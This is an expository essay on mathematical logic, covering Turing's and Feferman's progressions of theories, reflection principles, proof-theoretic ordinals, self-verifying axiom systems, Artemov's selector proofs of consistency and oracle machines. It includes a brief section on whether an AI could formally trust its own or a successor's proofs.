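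This argument doesn't depend on the infinitely many consistency statements below stage ω either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proof has to go to ω + 1 only because ω is the first stage whose notation contains a program, and so the first where one can insert an odd description of the axioms. One could also insert it at the start. Let PA′ have the axioms of PA, together with 0 = 1 if some number fails the test. If θ is true, PA′ has exactly the same axioms as PA, but the consistency of PA′, under this description, obviously implies θ.

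### The Riemann hypothesis

A famous problem that mathematicians have only just solved shows how little the theorem helps. In *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Yates (2026) traces the Riemann hypothesis to 1859, when Bernhard Riemann connected the distribution of the prime numbers to the behaviour of what is now known as the zeta function. The hypothesis concerns the complex numbers at which this function is zero, so it does not look like a Π1 sentence. But Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that it is equivalent to the statement that, for every positive whole number n,

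σ(n) ≤ H + e^H × ln H

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n and H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.32. If the inequality failed for some n, a calculation with enough decimal places would reveal it. The hypothesis is therefore equivalent to a Π1 sentence: for every n and every k, a calculation to k decimal places does not reveal a violation at n.

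Anyone with this inequality could write down Turing's program e for it and, from that, the number suc(lim(e)). The theory T_suc(lim(e)) proves the Riemann hypothesis by the short argument above. But nobody could tell whether suc(lim(e)) is a notation for ω + 1 or a number whose theory is inconsistent, because this depends on whether the hypothesis is true.

The answer came on November 20, 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, released a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proof is 17 million lines long. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof are correct. So suc(lim(e)) is a notation for ω + 1, but mathematicians learned this from the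 proof, to which the notation contributed nothing.

Turing recognized this in his own example, Fermat's last theorem, which is also a Π1 sentence. Walsh quotes his verdict that the completeness theorem "as usual is of no value", since accepting the notation already assumes that the sentence is true.

### Why local reflection goes no further

Turing had hoped to cover Π2 sentences as well as Π1 sentences. He called Π2 sentences number-theoretic theorems, and one example is the statement that there are infinitely many pairs of twin primes. He tried to show that a progression based on a form of local reflection proves every true Π2 sentence, but Feferman showed in 1962 that it does not.

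Let T* be PA together with every true Π1 sentence as an axiom. T* is not a formal system, because no program can list its axioms, but it proves everything that any stage of a local reflection progression proves. The proof is by induction on the stages. T* contains PA, and if it contains every theory below a limit stage, it contains the theory at the limit too. This leaves the successor stages. Suppose T* contains T_b, and consider a new axiom of the next theory, "if T_b proves A, then A". There are two cases:

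- T_b proves A. Then T* proves A as well, and the axiom follows.
- T_b does not prove A. Then "T_b does not prove A" is a true Π1 sentence, so it is an axiom of T*, and the new axiom follows because its "if" part is false.

T* in turn cannot prove every true Π2 sentence. A sentence is provable in T* if it has a proof whose extra axioms are all true Π1 sentences, and this condition is Σ2. T* proves only truths, so if it proved every true Π2 sentence, a Σ2 formula would define truth for Π2 sentences. A version of Tarski's argument for this level of the arithmetical hierarchy shows that no such formula exists.

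The same limit applies to consistency progressions, since consistency is weaker than local reflection. Turing's theorem therefore cannot be strengthened. Across all their stages, these progressions prove exactly what follows from PA and the true Π1 sentences.

### Feferman's completeness theorem

This argument does not apply to uniform reflection. If T_b proves φ(n) for every n, then T* proves each φ(n) too, but it may not prove ∀x φ(x), which the new axiom yields.

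Feferman showed that this difference is enough to reach every truth of arithmetic. For every true arithmetical sentence φ, there is a notation a in O such that the uniform reflection progression over PA proves φ at stage a. The original proof was notoriously difficult and used increasingly entangled applications of the recursion theorem. It showed that a can be chosen to denote an ordinal below ω^(ω^(ω+1)).

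Pakhomov and colleagues give a much simpler proof, which repeats uniform reflection along a computable order instead of along notations in O. Its main idea is to convert a sentence into an order that is a well-order if and only if the sentence is true.

The twin prime statement shows how. For each number x, a program tests x, x + 1, x + 2 and so on until it finds a pair of twin primes beyond x. It writes each tested number to the left of the one before, which gives one row for each x. Placing the rows in order from left to right, starting with row 0, gives a single line. If there are infinitely many twin primes, every row is finite and the whole line has length ω. If there are none beyond some x, row x continues to the left forever and the line is not a well-order. A single program can compare any two entries in either case.

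The general proof has three steps:

1. For every arithmetical sentence φ there is a computable order L that is a well-order if and only if φ is true. ACA₀, a theory about numbers and sets of numbers with the same arithmetical theorems as PA, proves this equivalence.
2. Adding "L is a well-order" to ACA₀ yields the same arithmetical theorems as adding transfinite induction along L to PA. So PA with this induction proves φ.
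3. Repeating uniform reflection along L, with one more element added at the top, proves transfinite induction along L, and therefore φ.

To construct L in general, one rewrites "φ is false" as "there is a function f that passes a check at every finite stage". The finite sequences of values that pass the check so far form a tree, and φ is true if and only if this tree has no infinite branch. L arranges the tree in a line by placing everything that grows out of a point to its left, much as the rows of tested numbers grow to the left.

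The last step uses Löb's theorem to show that the theory at stage a proves induction up to every b below a. By the theorem, it is enough to show in PA that this claim holds if PA proves it. So assume PA proves it. Then, for any b below a, PA proves that the theory at stage b proves induction up to every c below b. The theory at stage a has uniform reflection for stage b, so it proves that induction up to c holds for every c below b. This amounts to induction up to b, as the claim requires.

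This argument does not require L to be a well-order. If φ is false, the same construction still works and the resulting theory proves φ, just as Turing's does for a false Π1 sentence.

Pakhomov and colleagues also give a proof from two theorems that were available to Feferman, Löb's theorem of 1955 and a 1956 theorem of Kurt Schütte. Schütte studied proofs that can use the ω-rule, which derives ∀x φ(x) from the infinitely many premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), and so on. Every true arithmetical sentence has such a proof, and a mechanical search generates it as an infinite tree. Uniform reflection can then replace the ω-rule at each point of the tree. This makes the role of the sentence's truth easier to see, because knowing that the tree is a proof requires knowing that every branch ends, and a statement about all numbers has infinitely many branches to check.

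### How many repetitions are needed

Pakhomov and colleagues found how long the orders must be. Repeating uniform reflection along a computable order of length ω^n + 1 is enough to prove a true Π(2n+1) sentence. A true Π3 sentence therefore needs a length of at most ω + 1, and a true Π5 sentence at most ω² + 1. They use a theorem of Christopher Ash and Julia Knight that any Π(2n+1) sentence can be converted into a computable order, which has length ω^n if the sentence is true and is not a well-order if it is false.

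The bound is sharp, since for every n ≥ 1 some true Π(2n) sentence has no proof along any computable order of length ω^n or less. The argument resembles the one for local reflection. All the theories along these orders are contained in a single sound theory whose axioms include all true Σ(2n) sentences. Provability in that theory is a Σ(2n) condition, so it cannot coincide with truth for Π(2n) sentences.

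Progressions along notations in O must be somewhat longer, because notations contain information that a computable order may lack, such as which elements are successors and which are limits, and this leaves less room to encode a sentence. Along notations, ω^(n+1) + 1 is enough for every true Π(2n+1) sentence. For n = 0 this is Turing's ω + 1, whereas among arbitrary computable orders a single element is enough for a Π1 sentence. Pakhomov and colleagues suspect that the bound for notations is sharp at each level but have not proved it. They show that every true arithmetical sentence has a proof at some notation below ω^ω, and that no smaller bound works for all of them.

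These ordinals are tiny compared with ε0, which measures the strength of PA. If every arithmetical truth has a proof below ω^ω, then the length of the shortest progression that proves a sentence is almost no guide to how hard the sentence is. Pakhomov and colleagues therefore regard Feferman's theorem as a negative result.

### What the completeness theorems are worth

Gödel's theorem rules out a fully mechanical method for proving all number-theoretic truths, but Turing saw a possible benefit in a complete progression, which would at least confine the non-mechanical part to deciding whether a given expression names an ordinal. This does not reduce the problem to an easier one, because recognising a suitable notation is at least as hard as recognising that the sentence to be proved is true, and in general much harder. No arithmetical formula defines O, the set of ordinal notations, whereas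 the truth of any one sentence is a question within arithmetic.

A path through O is a sequence of notations fixed in advance, so using one avoids having to choose a new notation for each sentence. It contains one notation for every computable ordinal, each below all the later ones. Feferman proved that uniform reflection along some paths proves every arithmetical truth. But according to Walsh, no such path has a definition of the form "there is a set of numbers such that ...", followed by an arithmetical condition. The set of all arithmetical truths does have a definition of that form, so a complete path is harder to define than the set of truths it was meant to prove.

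Turing also hoped to classify theorems by depth, with deeper theorems needing larger ordinals. He realised that this makes sense only if the progression is invariant, meaning that all notations for the same ordinal give the same theorems. A progression cannot be both invariant and complete. If it were, every notation for ω + 1 would give the same theory, and that theory would prove every true Π1 sentence, which no sound formal system can do, by Gödel's first theorem.

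Peculiar notations cause the same trouble when logicians measure theories by transfinite induction, as Gentzen did for PA. Walsh recounts Kreisel's result that induction along a sufficiently contrived order of length ω can prove the consistency of any reasonable theory. Conversely, Beklemishev showed that for any computable ordinal, however large, there is an order of that length along which induction does not prove the theory consistent. Logicians call the task of separating natural notations from contrived ones the canonicity problem. The two main ways to deal with it are to demand a proof that each order is a well-order before using it, or to fix a natural system of notations from the start.

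### Autonomous progressions

An autonomous progression may advance to a stage only if an earlier stage has proved that the order leading up to it is well-founded, meaning it has no infinite descending sequence. This blocks Turing's trick, because one would have to prove that the notation encoding the Riemann hypothesis names an ordinal before using it, and that proof would already establish the hypothesis.

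One such progression repeats uniform reflection over PA along the usual notations. PA cannot state that an order is well-founded, because that would mean quantifying over all sets of numbers, but it can prove transfinite induction along the order instead. It proves this for every ordinal below ε0, so the progression may pass through all those stages. Let ε_α be the ordinals that satisfy ω^x = x, listed in increasing order from ε0. The stages below ε0 together prove induction up to every ordinal below ε_(ε0), so the progression may continue that far. Each further round extends the progression in the same way, but none reaches the first ordinal α for which ε_α = α.

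In the 1960s Feferman and Schütte independently applied this idea to theories that cover sets of numbers as well as numbers. They wanted to find out how much mathematics is predicative, meaning that it never defines a set by referring to a collection that contains it. In these theories sets have levels, and a set's definition may refer only to sets of lower levels. One may introduce the sets of level α only after proving that α is well-founded. They found that Γ0 is the first ordinal this process cannot reach.

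A sequence of functions on the ordinals leads up to Γ0. The first is φ₀(γ) = ω^γ. The next, φ₁, lists the ordinals that φ₀ leaves unchanged, which are ε0, ε1 and so on. Then φ₂ lists the ordinals that φ₁ leaves unchanged, beginning with the ordinal at which the progression over PA stops. In general, for every ordinal α > 0, φ_α lists the ordinals that all the earlier functions leave unchanged. Γ0 is the first ordinal α for which φ_α(0) = α.

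Reflection also yields ATR₀, a well-known theory of this strength that allows one to repeat arithmetical definitions of sets along any well-order. Logicians often take ATR₀ to embody predicative mathematics. Cordón–Franco and colleagues show that it is equivalent to a much weaker theory plus one strong consistency principle. The principle states that, for every well-order, the weaker theory remains consistent even if its proofs may use any given set of numbers as an oracle and nest the ω-rule along that order.

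Requiring autonomy makes a progression incomplete. A program can list every theorem that an autonomous progression reaches, since each step requires a proof that the program can check. The progression is therefore equivalent to a formal system, and if it is sound, it cannot prove that system's consistency.

It is also debatable whether someone who accepts every step must stop where the progression does. A person who could survey the whole process and see that each step is legitimate seems to have a reason to take another. The usual reply is that such a survey requires a general concept of well-order, which the predicative standpoint does not supply. Like the similar reply about PRA, this defends the position by denying its holder an overview that everyone else has.

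### Natural notations

The other remedy keeps Turing's idea of depth but does not try to cover all notations. Beklemishev fixes the standard notations for the ordinals below ε0 and a little beyond, and starts from EA⁺, which is EA with a function for towers of exponentials. The Π1 ordinal of a theory T measures how many times one can add a consistency statement to EA⁺ before the result proves something T does not. The ordinal is informative if the theory reached at that stage has the same Π1 theorems as T.

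PA passes this test, and its Π1 ordinal is ε0. Repeatedly adding consistency statements to EA⁺, through all the stages below ε0, gives a theory that proves exactly the same Π1 sentences as PA. The Π1 ordinal of PA + Con(PA) is ε0 × 2, so adding Con(PA) to PA corresponds to another ε0 steps over EA⁺.

A theorem of Ulf Schmerl explains why ε0 appears. Repeating uniform reflection for Π(n+1) formulas α times yields the same Πn theorems as repeating reflection for Πn formulas ω^α times. One use of reflection at a high level can therefore be translated down to repeated consistency statements, one level at a time. Each step down turns α repetitions into ω^α, which builds a tower of powers of ω. PA amounts to EA with uniform reflection for formulas of every level, so the towers can be arbitrarily tall, and their limit is ε0.

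This comes close to what Turing wanted, but it depends on choosing the right notations beforehand. Beklemishev has tried to make that choice less arbitrary by building the notations from reflection principles. Each notation is a string of consistency statements of various strengths, and one notation comes before another if it has lower consistency strength. The principles that make up PA then produce the ordering of length ε0. Walsh finds this promising but thinks the known results are still too coarse to single out these notations as the correct ones.

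There is also some evidence that adding consistency is the right step to repeat. Smaller steps exist, since logicians have constructed statements, such as "slow consistency", that PA cannot prove but that are weaker than Con(PA). But Antonio Montalbán and Walsh proved that no well-behaved rule takes a smaller step every time. If a computable rule strengthens every consistent sentence, never by more than its consistency statement, and gives stronger outputs for stronger inputs, then it must agree exactly with the consistency statement for some true sentences, and these can be arbitrarily strong.

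### Natural theories and reflection ranks

One theory is weaker than another in consistency strength if its consistency follows from the other's but not the other way round. Some theories are not comparable in this way, and there are infinite sequences in which each theory is weaker than the one before. All the known examples of either come from self-reference and similar devices. The theories that arise in practice, from weak fragments of arithmetic to strong extensions of set theory, appear to form a well-order if theories of equal strength are counted as one. This holds even for extensions of set theory that contradict each other. Sy Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann report that people have called this apparent well-ordering "one of the great mysteries of the foundations of mathematics".

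This is hard to explain because nobody has a mathematical definition of a natural theory. Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh avoided needing one by comparing theories in a different way. They considered theories that extend ACA₀ and so can express statements about sets of numbers. A Π¹₁ sentence states that every set of numbers has some arithmetical property, and a theory is Π¹₁-sound if all the Π¹₁ sentences it proves are true. They showed that there is no infinite sequence of Π¹₁-sound theories in which each proves that the next is Π¹₁-sound.

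The proof again uses Gödel's second theorem. Let D be the statement that such a sequence exists, and reason in ACA₀ + D about a sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, .... Let E be the statement that there is a sequence starting with T₁ in which each theory proves that the next is Π¹₁-sound. E is true, because T₁, T₂, ... is such a sequence. T₀ cannot refute E, because the negation of E is a Π¹₁ sentence and T₀ proves no false ones. So T₀ + E is consistent. But T₀ proves that T₁ is Π¹₁-sound, which together with E implies D. Therefore ACA₀ + D is consistent. Since we reasoned in ACA₀ + D, that theory proves its own consistency and must be inconsistent. So ACA₀ refutes D.

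Since no sequence of these theories can descend forever, each theory has an ordinal rank. A theory has rank 0 if it proves no such theory to be Π¹₁-sound. Otherwise, its rank is the smallest ordinal above the ranks of all the theories it proves to be Π¹₁-sound. Pakhomov and Walsh showed that for Π¹₁-sound theories above a certain modest strength, this reflection rank equals the standard proof-theoretic ordinal, the smallest ordinal above the lengths of all computable well-orders that the theory proves to be well-founded. Contrived notations cause no problem here, because an order counts only if the theory proves it to be well-founded.

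The theorem explains part of the pattern among natural theories. When logicians prove that one theory establishes the consistency of another, their proof often shows that it also establishes the other's Π¹₁-soundness, and in that case no infinite descent is possible. The theorem does not explain why natural theories are always comparable. Two theories can have the same reflection rank even though neither one's consistency implies the other's, and no one knows why this never seems to happen with natural theories.

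## Systems that prove their own consistency

Each theory in a progression depends on a later one to prove its consistency. A theory that could prove its own consistency would not need the later one. Gödel's second theorem rules this out for consistent theories that contain enough arithmetic and state their consistency in a single sentence, using a standard description of their axioms. Logicians have tried dropping these conditions. Solomon Feferman changed the description of the axioms, Dan Willard weakened the arithmetic, and Sergei Artemov replaced the single sentence with an infinite list.

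### Describing the axioms differently

In 1960 Feferman published a roundabout description of the axioms of PA. Under the usual description, a sentence is an axiom if it is on a list with a fixed order. Feferman's description also requires the axioms up to and including that sentence to be consistent with each other. If PA is consistent, this extra condition excludes nothing, so both descriptions pick out the same axioms.

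PA can prove the consistency statement built on this description. If a contradiction followed from axioms that meet the description, its proof would use only finitely many of them, and one of those would come last on the list. Since that last axiom meets the description, the axioms up to and including it are consistent. But the proof derives a contradiction from them, which is impossible.

*Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) classifies Feferman's description of the axioms as Π1. Recognising an axiom under this description requires knowing that no proof from the axioms so far leads to a contradiction, which no finite check can establish. Gödel's argument fails here because it relies on the condition T ⊢ □A → □□A. This condition holds for ordinary provability because a proof can be checked step by step in T, which is impossible if T has no way to check what counts as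 an axiom.

Feferman's statement gives no reassurance about PA, because it would be true even if PA were inconsistent. Its description would then cover only the axioms before the first one that introduces an inconsistency. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, gives the cruder example of redefining "provable" as "provable and different from 0 = 1", which lets a theory prove at once that 0 = 1 is not "provable". According to *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016), Feferman also found a general way to alter a provability predicate so that its consistency statement becomes strictly weaker or strictly stronger. "PA is consistent" therefore does not correspond to a specific sentence of arithmetic until someone specifies how to describe PA's axioms and proofs.

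### Arithmetic without guaranteed products

Starting in 1993, Willard developed what he called self-verifying axiom systems. These systems can express that z is the product of x and y and check particular cases, but they cannot prove that every pair of numbers has a product.

This matters because multiplication lengthens numbers much faster than addition does. Adding two n-digit numbers gives at most n + 1 digits, while multiplying them gives about 2n. A theory that can prove products always exist can quickly prove that very long numbers exist, and the codes of proofs are very long numbers. In the step from □A to □□A, a theory starts with the code of one proof and derives the existence of a longer proof that verifies the first. Without guaranteed products, it may be unable to prove that the longer proof's code exists.

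Willard's systems include their own consistency as an axiom. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence that amounts to "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms and this one". By Gödel's theorem, adding such a sentence to PA makes it inconsistent, but Willard proved that certain weaker systems stay consistent. They can then prove their own consistency in one line by citing the axiom. The reason to believe the axiom is Willard's argument, which uses mathematics from outside the system.

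The systems that guarantee that all sums exist, but not all products, prove their own consistency only for semantic tableau proofs, a restricted format. A tableau breaks a statement into parts in search of a counterexample and cannot use lemmas, so it may be far longer than an ordinary proof of the same theorem. To cover ordinary proofs, Willard had to drop the guarantee for sums as well. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) reports that the tableau versions fail once one assumes that all products exist. However, one of them can include an idealised version of a computer's floating-point multiplication, which rounds its results.

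It is hard to reason about programs in such a system. Under an efficient coding, joining two texts end to end is about as demanding as multiplying two numbers. A theory that cannot prove that every pair of numbers has a product therefore cannot prove that every pair of texts can be joined.

### Selector proofs

Artemov (2024) keeps PA and its usual provability predicate, but denies that consistency has to be a single sentence. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* replaces Con(PA) with the consistency scheme, which contains the sentence "n does not code a proof in PA of 0 = 1" for each number n.

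The scheme is an example of a serial property, a sequence of sentences F₀, F₁, F₂, ... that a simple program can list. Write t:F for "t is a proof of F in PA". A selector proof of a serial property in PA has two parts:

- The **selector** is a program s that takes any number n and produces a proof in PA of F_n.
- The **verifier** is a single proof in PA that the selector always succeeds, that is, a proof of ∀x s(x):F_x.

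Mathematicians already use such proofs. Complete induction is the principle that if a formula holds of a number whenever it holds of all smaller ones, then it holds of every number. The textbook proof derives this for any formula ψ by applying ordinary induction to "ψ holds of every number below x". No single sentence of PA covers all formulas ψ, so the textbook proof is a recipe for infinitely many proofs, together with an argument that the recipe works.

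Artemov also relies on explicit reflection, the fact that for any particular text t and sentence F,

PA ⊢ t:F → F

If t is a proof of F, then PA proves F, and so also proves the implication "if t is a proof of F, then F". If t is not a proof of F, PA can confirm this by checking t, and the implication holds because its first part is false. This argument does not work for □F → F, which gives no particular text to check, and by Löb's theorem PA proves □F → F only when it proves F. Gödel noticed explicit reflection in a 1938 lecture that was not published until 1995, by which time Artemov and T. Strassen had rediscovered it.

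Selector proofs give PA no new theorems. If PA proves that, for every x, s(x) is a proof of F_x, then it proves this for x = 7. Since s(7) is a particular text, PA can then prove F₇ by explicit reflection.

### PA's proof of its consistency scheme

The obvious argument that PA is consistent is that all its theorems are true and 0 = 1 is false. PA cannot express this argument, because by Tarski's theorem it has no truth predicate for all its sentences. It can, however, define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Artemov's selector uses this to deal with each derivation separately. Given a derivation D in PA, it writes a proof with the following steps:

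1. Find a level n high enough to cover every formula in D, and write out the formula Tr_n that defines truth up to that level.
2. Prove that the axioms used in D are true according to Tr_n.
3. Prove that the rules of inference preserve this kind of truth, so every line of D is true.
4. Prove that 0 = 1 is not true according to Tr_n. Hence it is not a line of D.

PA can verify that this recipe works for every D, so the consistency scheme has a selector proof in PA.

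This does not contradict Gödel's theorem. A proof of Con(PA) would be a finite text and so use only finitely many axioms, but more complex derivations require more complex truth definitions, which need ever more of PA's induction axioms. In *Non-Compact Proofs*, Artemov (2025) calls a selector proof compact if some finite part of PA is enough for all the proofs the selector produces. In *Properties of Selector Proofs*, Gadsby (2025) shows that a compact selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2), ... can be turned into an ordinary proof of ∀x F(x), because PA proves uniform reflection for each finite part of itself. Gödel's theorem therefore rules out compact selector proofs of PA's consistency but allows non-compact ones.

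### PA with iterated consistency axioms

Artemov's simplest example came from a question Moshe Vardi asked in 2021. Let PA₀, PA₁, PA₂, ... be the finite stages of the consistency progression over PA, and let PA^ω be their union, stage ω.

If the highest consistency axiom used in a derivation D in PA^ω is Con(PA₄), then D is a derivation in PA₅. But Con(PA₅) is also an axiom of PA^ω, and it implies that D does not prove 0 = 1. The same method works for every derivation, so PA^ω seems to prove its own consistency. Vardi asked what was wrong with this argument.

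Artemov answers that nothing is wrong. The selector finds a theory PAₙ that contains D, then uses Con(PAₙ), and PA can easily verify that this always works. PA^ω still does not prove the single sentence Con(PA^ω), which the progression adds only at stage ω + 1.

In this example, though, the selector justifies D with a stronger axiom than any in D. Someone who doubted Con(PA₄) would hardly be reassured by Con(PA₅). The proof for PA has the same weakness, but less obviously. By Gödel's theorem, if a finite part of PA contains enough arithmetic, proving it consistent requires axioms from outside that part.

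### Which formula expresses consistency?

Artemov argues that the scheme is closer than Con(PA) to what Hilbert wanted. Hilbert's method, which resembles a selector with a verifier, was to find an operation that transforms any derivation into a form that cannot end in a contradiction, and to prove that the operation always succeeds.

Artemov also thinks Con(PA) is too strong. Since PA does not prove it, Con(PA) is false in some nonstandard models of arithmetic. In these models, one of the extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2, ... satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1". No actual proof has such a code, so on this view Con(PA) is false in these models because of objects that have nothing to do with consistency.

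Richard Kimberly Heck objected to this on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. In *Forward*, Heck (2019) asked what it could mean to understand Con(PA) except in its standard interpretation, where variables range over the ordinary numbers. Under that interpretation, Con(PA) is true exactly when PA is consistent. Artemov replied that a formula's truth value depends on its interpretation. But this is true of every general statement in arithmetic. In a nonstandard model, for example, "x² + y² = 3 has no solution" also covers the model's extra elements, yet nobody concludes that it fails to express a fact about ordinary numbers.

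Artemov (2025) makes the difficulty clearer in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*. He proves that PA is consistent if and only if every sentence in the scheme is true, then formalises the proof in PA, where "PA is consistent" becomes Con(PA). PA therefore proves that Con(PA) is equivalent to the statement that every sentence in the scheme is true. That statement is as strong as Con(PA), although the scheme as a list of axioms is weaker, because PA already proves each sentence in it.

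Heck also objects that the formal result is too easy to obtain. In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, Heck (2019) shows that for any theory T containing Robinson arithmetic, a weak part of PA can prove that T proves every sentence in its own consistency scheme. This holds even when T is PA with the added axiom 0 = 1. As with PA, either a computation in T confirms the sentence, or T is inconsistent and proves everything.

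Artemov replied that this was not the notion of consistency he was proposing. Heck answered that Artemov's argument was just an informal proof of the same thing. In his 2024 paper, Artemov agrees that a selector based on Heck's two cases would be a fake, because it produces the desired sentence even for a derivation that does end in 0 = 1. He therefore also requires an informal proof explaining why no derivation can end that way. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, adds that the traditional view depends on informal judgment too, since it requires rejecting Rosser's predicate as a misrepresentation of provability.

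This reply is reasonable, but it means that a program checking only the verifier cannot tell a real consistency proof from a fake one. Grobner builds the requirement into the definition, so the selector must collect the finitely many axioms used in a derivation and prove in T that they are consistent. Grobner shows that such a selector proof exists for every extension of PA in the language of arithmetic, and for ZF set theory and its extensions.

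Those extensions of PA include PA plus "PA is inconsistent", which proves its own inconsistency. So even under the stricter definition, a theory can have a selector proof of its consistency scheme and also prove the single sentence stating that it is inconsistent.

Gadsby's paper gives an exact measure of what these proofs establish. If F is a property that a program can test, PA has a selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2), ... exactly when

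PA ⊢ Con(PA) → ∀x F(x)

For PA's own consistency scheme, the right-hand side of the equivalence is Con(PA) → Con(PA), which is trivial. Gadsby notes that selectors obtained from the equivalence need not meet Artemov's informal requirement.

The equivalence also explains a limit that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire discovered independently in 2019. PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA). If it did, PA + Con(PA) would prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem. Artemov cites this limit to show that his method does not make every true Π1 sentence provable as a scheme. Gadsby shows that adding a second layer of selectors, to prove facts about the first, does not make anything more provable.

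### Self-verifying AI

In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov claims that these results remove "a long-standing perceived logical barrier" to self-verifying theorem provers and AI. He also uses them against the Lucas–Penrose argument that human minds can do something no machine can. Artemov (2026) says in *Two Models of Consistency* that PA certifies "every actual derivation it can ever perform". One would then only have to check a single finite proof, perhaps with an independent proof checker, instead of trusting infinitely many derivations.

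But a checker can confirm only that the finite text is a valid proof in PA. To conclude that PA is consistent, one also has to trust what PA proves. If some number k coded a proof of 0 = 1, the selector would still produce a PA proof that k codes no such proof, and the verifier would still be valid.

The same problem affects an application Artemov proposes. Suppose PA proves ∀x F(x), where F is a property a program can test, and someone asks why F(n) must hold for a particular n. Since a consistent PA proves no false Π1 sentence, F(n) could fail only if some k coded a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov says that the selector proof rules out such a k. But the selector proof only supplies another theorem of PA, and the original question was whether to believe PA's theorems. His informal argument may persuade someone who already accepts PA's axioms as true, but that person has a direct reason to accept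 F(n).

An AI can certify a proof it already has, but this adds little, because it can read the last line to see whether the proof ends in 0 = 1, and it can check the proof and then accept its conclusion, as explicit reflection allows. But an AI deciding whether to trust a successor may have to approve the successor's future conclusions before seeing the proofs. That requires □F → F, or at least a general statement of consistency, and a selector proof provides neither.

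Selector proofs are more useful where the individual cases are hard. PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, but according to Gadsby the theorem has a selector proof in PA. A program can compute a Goodstein sequence from its starting value and stop at zero. For any given starting value, an AI that reasons in PA can generate a proof that this program halts, check the proof, and then run the program, though the program may take impossibly long to finish. The AI would need an additional axiom, such as uniform reflection for PA, to guarantee in advance that the program halts for every starting value.

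## Oracle machines and the questions they leave open

One way to get past a theory's limits is to add axioms. Another is to use an oracle machine, which receives answers it cannot compute, with no proof that they are right. Turing introduced these machines in the same 1939 paper as his progressions of theories, and gave the machines little more than a page.

### Turing's definition

Turing introduced oracles just to give an example of a problem that is not number-theoretic, meaning one that does not reduce to Π2 sentences. He supposed that "a kind of oracle" could solve every number-theoretic problem, and added only that it "cannot be a machine". An oracle machine is a Turing machine with one extra kind of step. When the machine enters a special state with a question written on its tape, the oracle's yes or no answer determines which of two states comes next.

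In *The Interplay Between Computability and Incomputability*, Soare (2008) suggests why Turing said an oracle could not be a machine. A machine could be built into the program, and the result would be an ordinary Turing machine. Turing's oracle would also have to decide whether any given program halts, which no program can do.

In the modern definition, the oracle is an extra read-only tape that records, for every number, whether it belongs to some set A. A can be any set, computable or not. A set B is Turing reducible to A if some program with oracle A can decide which numbers belong to B. Emil Post named this relation in 1944 and developed its theory after Turing had left the subject for wartime codebreaking. Post observed that a computation that ends can consult the oracle only finitely many times, so its result depends on only a finite part of the oracle.

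### One question to a halting oracle

A halting oracle answers whether a given ordinary program halts on a given input. With a single question, it can settle any Π1 sentence. Take Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes:

1. Write a program g that goes through 4, 6, 8 and so on, trying all pairs of smaller primes for each. It finds 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3 and 8 = 3 + 5, and continues. If it ever reaches an even number for which no pair works, it halts.
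2. Ask the oracle whether g halts.
3. If the answer is no, the conjecture is true. If the answer is yes, it is false.

A program can search all proofs in PA and halt if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. PA is consistent exactly when this program never halts, so a halting oracle can determine whether PA is consistent. The same method works for ZFC and every other formal system.

If the oracle answers yes, one can often check the answer by asking further questions, such as whether g finds a counterexample below a million, to narrow down where the counterexample lies. An ordinary computation can then confirm it, unless the number is too large to handle. But if the answer is no, there is no counterexample to look for, and the oracle provides no other evidence.

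Π2 sentences, such as the claim that there are infinitely many pairs of twin primes, are harder. To test this claim, a program could ask the oracle, for x = 0, 1, 2 and so on, whether some pair lies beyond x, and halt at the first no. The claim is true exactly when this program never halts. But the program uses the halting oracle, which only answers questions about programs that don't use an oracle.

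### The halting problem for oracle machines

No program with a halting oracle can predict all other programs with a halting oracle, for the same reason that no ordinary program can predict all ordinary programs.

Suppose a program H with a halting oracle could decide whether any program with the same oracle halts on a given input. One could write a program D that uses H to predict whether D halts on its own code, and then does the opposite. D needs only ordinary steps and H's oracle queries, so D is also a program with a halting oracle. H gives the wrong answer for D, so H does not exist.

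This proof works for any oracle. Turing gave a similar one for his own oracle, which is stronger than a halting oracle. Suppose an oracle machine could determine which oracle machines print infinitely many binary digits. Another oracle machine could then list those machines and, for each n, print the opposite of the nth machine's nth digit. It would also print infinitely many digits, so it would appear somewhere on the list, say in 50th place. Its 50th digit would then have to differ from itself. No oracle machine can therefore solve this problem, and Turing used it as his example of a problem that is not number-theoretic.

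The proofs assume that the oracle's answers are fixed and that it answers questions only about machines that cannot consult it. Reflective oracles, which a later section describes, relax these assumptions by sometimes answering at random.

### The jump and Post's theorem

The jump of a set A, written A′, is the set of programs that halt on their own code when they use A as an oracle. The empty set ∅ is useless as an oracle because every answer is no, so ∅′ is the ordinary halting problem. The second jump, ∅″, is the halting problem for programs with oracle ∅′, and ∅⁽ⁿ⁾ is the result of n jumps from ∅. A program with oracle A′ can decide A, but by the argument above no program with oracle A can decide A′.

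Post's theorem connects these jumps with the arithmetical hierarchy. A set is Σ(n+1) if and only if some program with oracle ∅⁽ⁿ⁾ can list its members. The case n = 1 shows why:

- **From Σ2 to halting.** A Σ2 sentence states that there is an x such that every y passes some computable test. A program with oracle ∅′ can try x = 0, 1, 2 and so on, asking each time whether every y passes. This is a Π1 question, so one query answers it. The program halts at the first x that works, so it halts exactly when the sentence is true.
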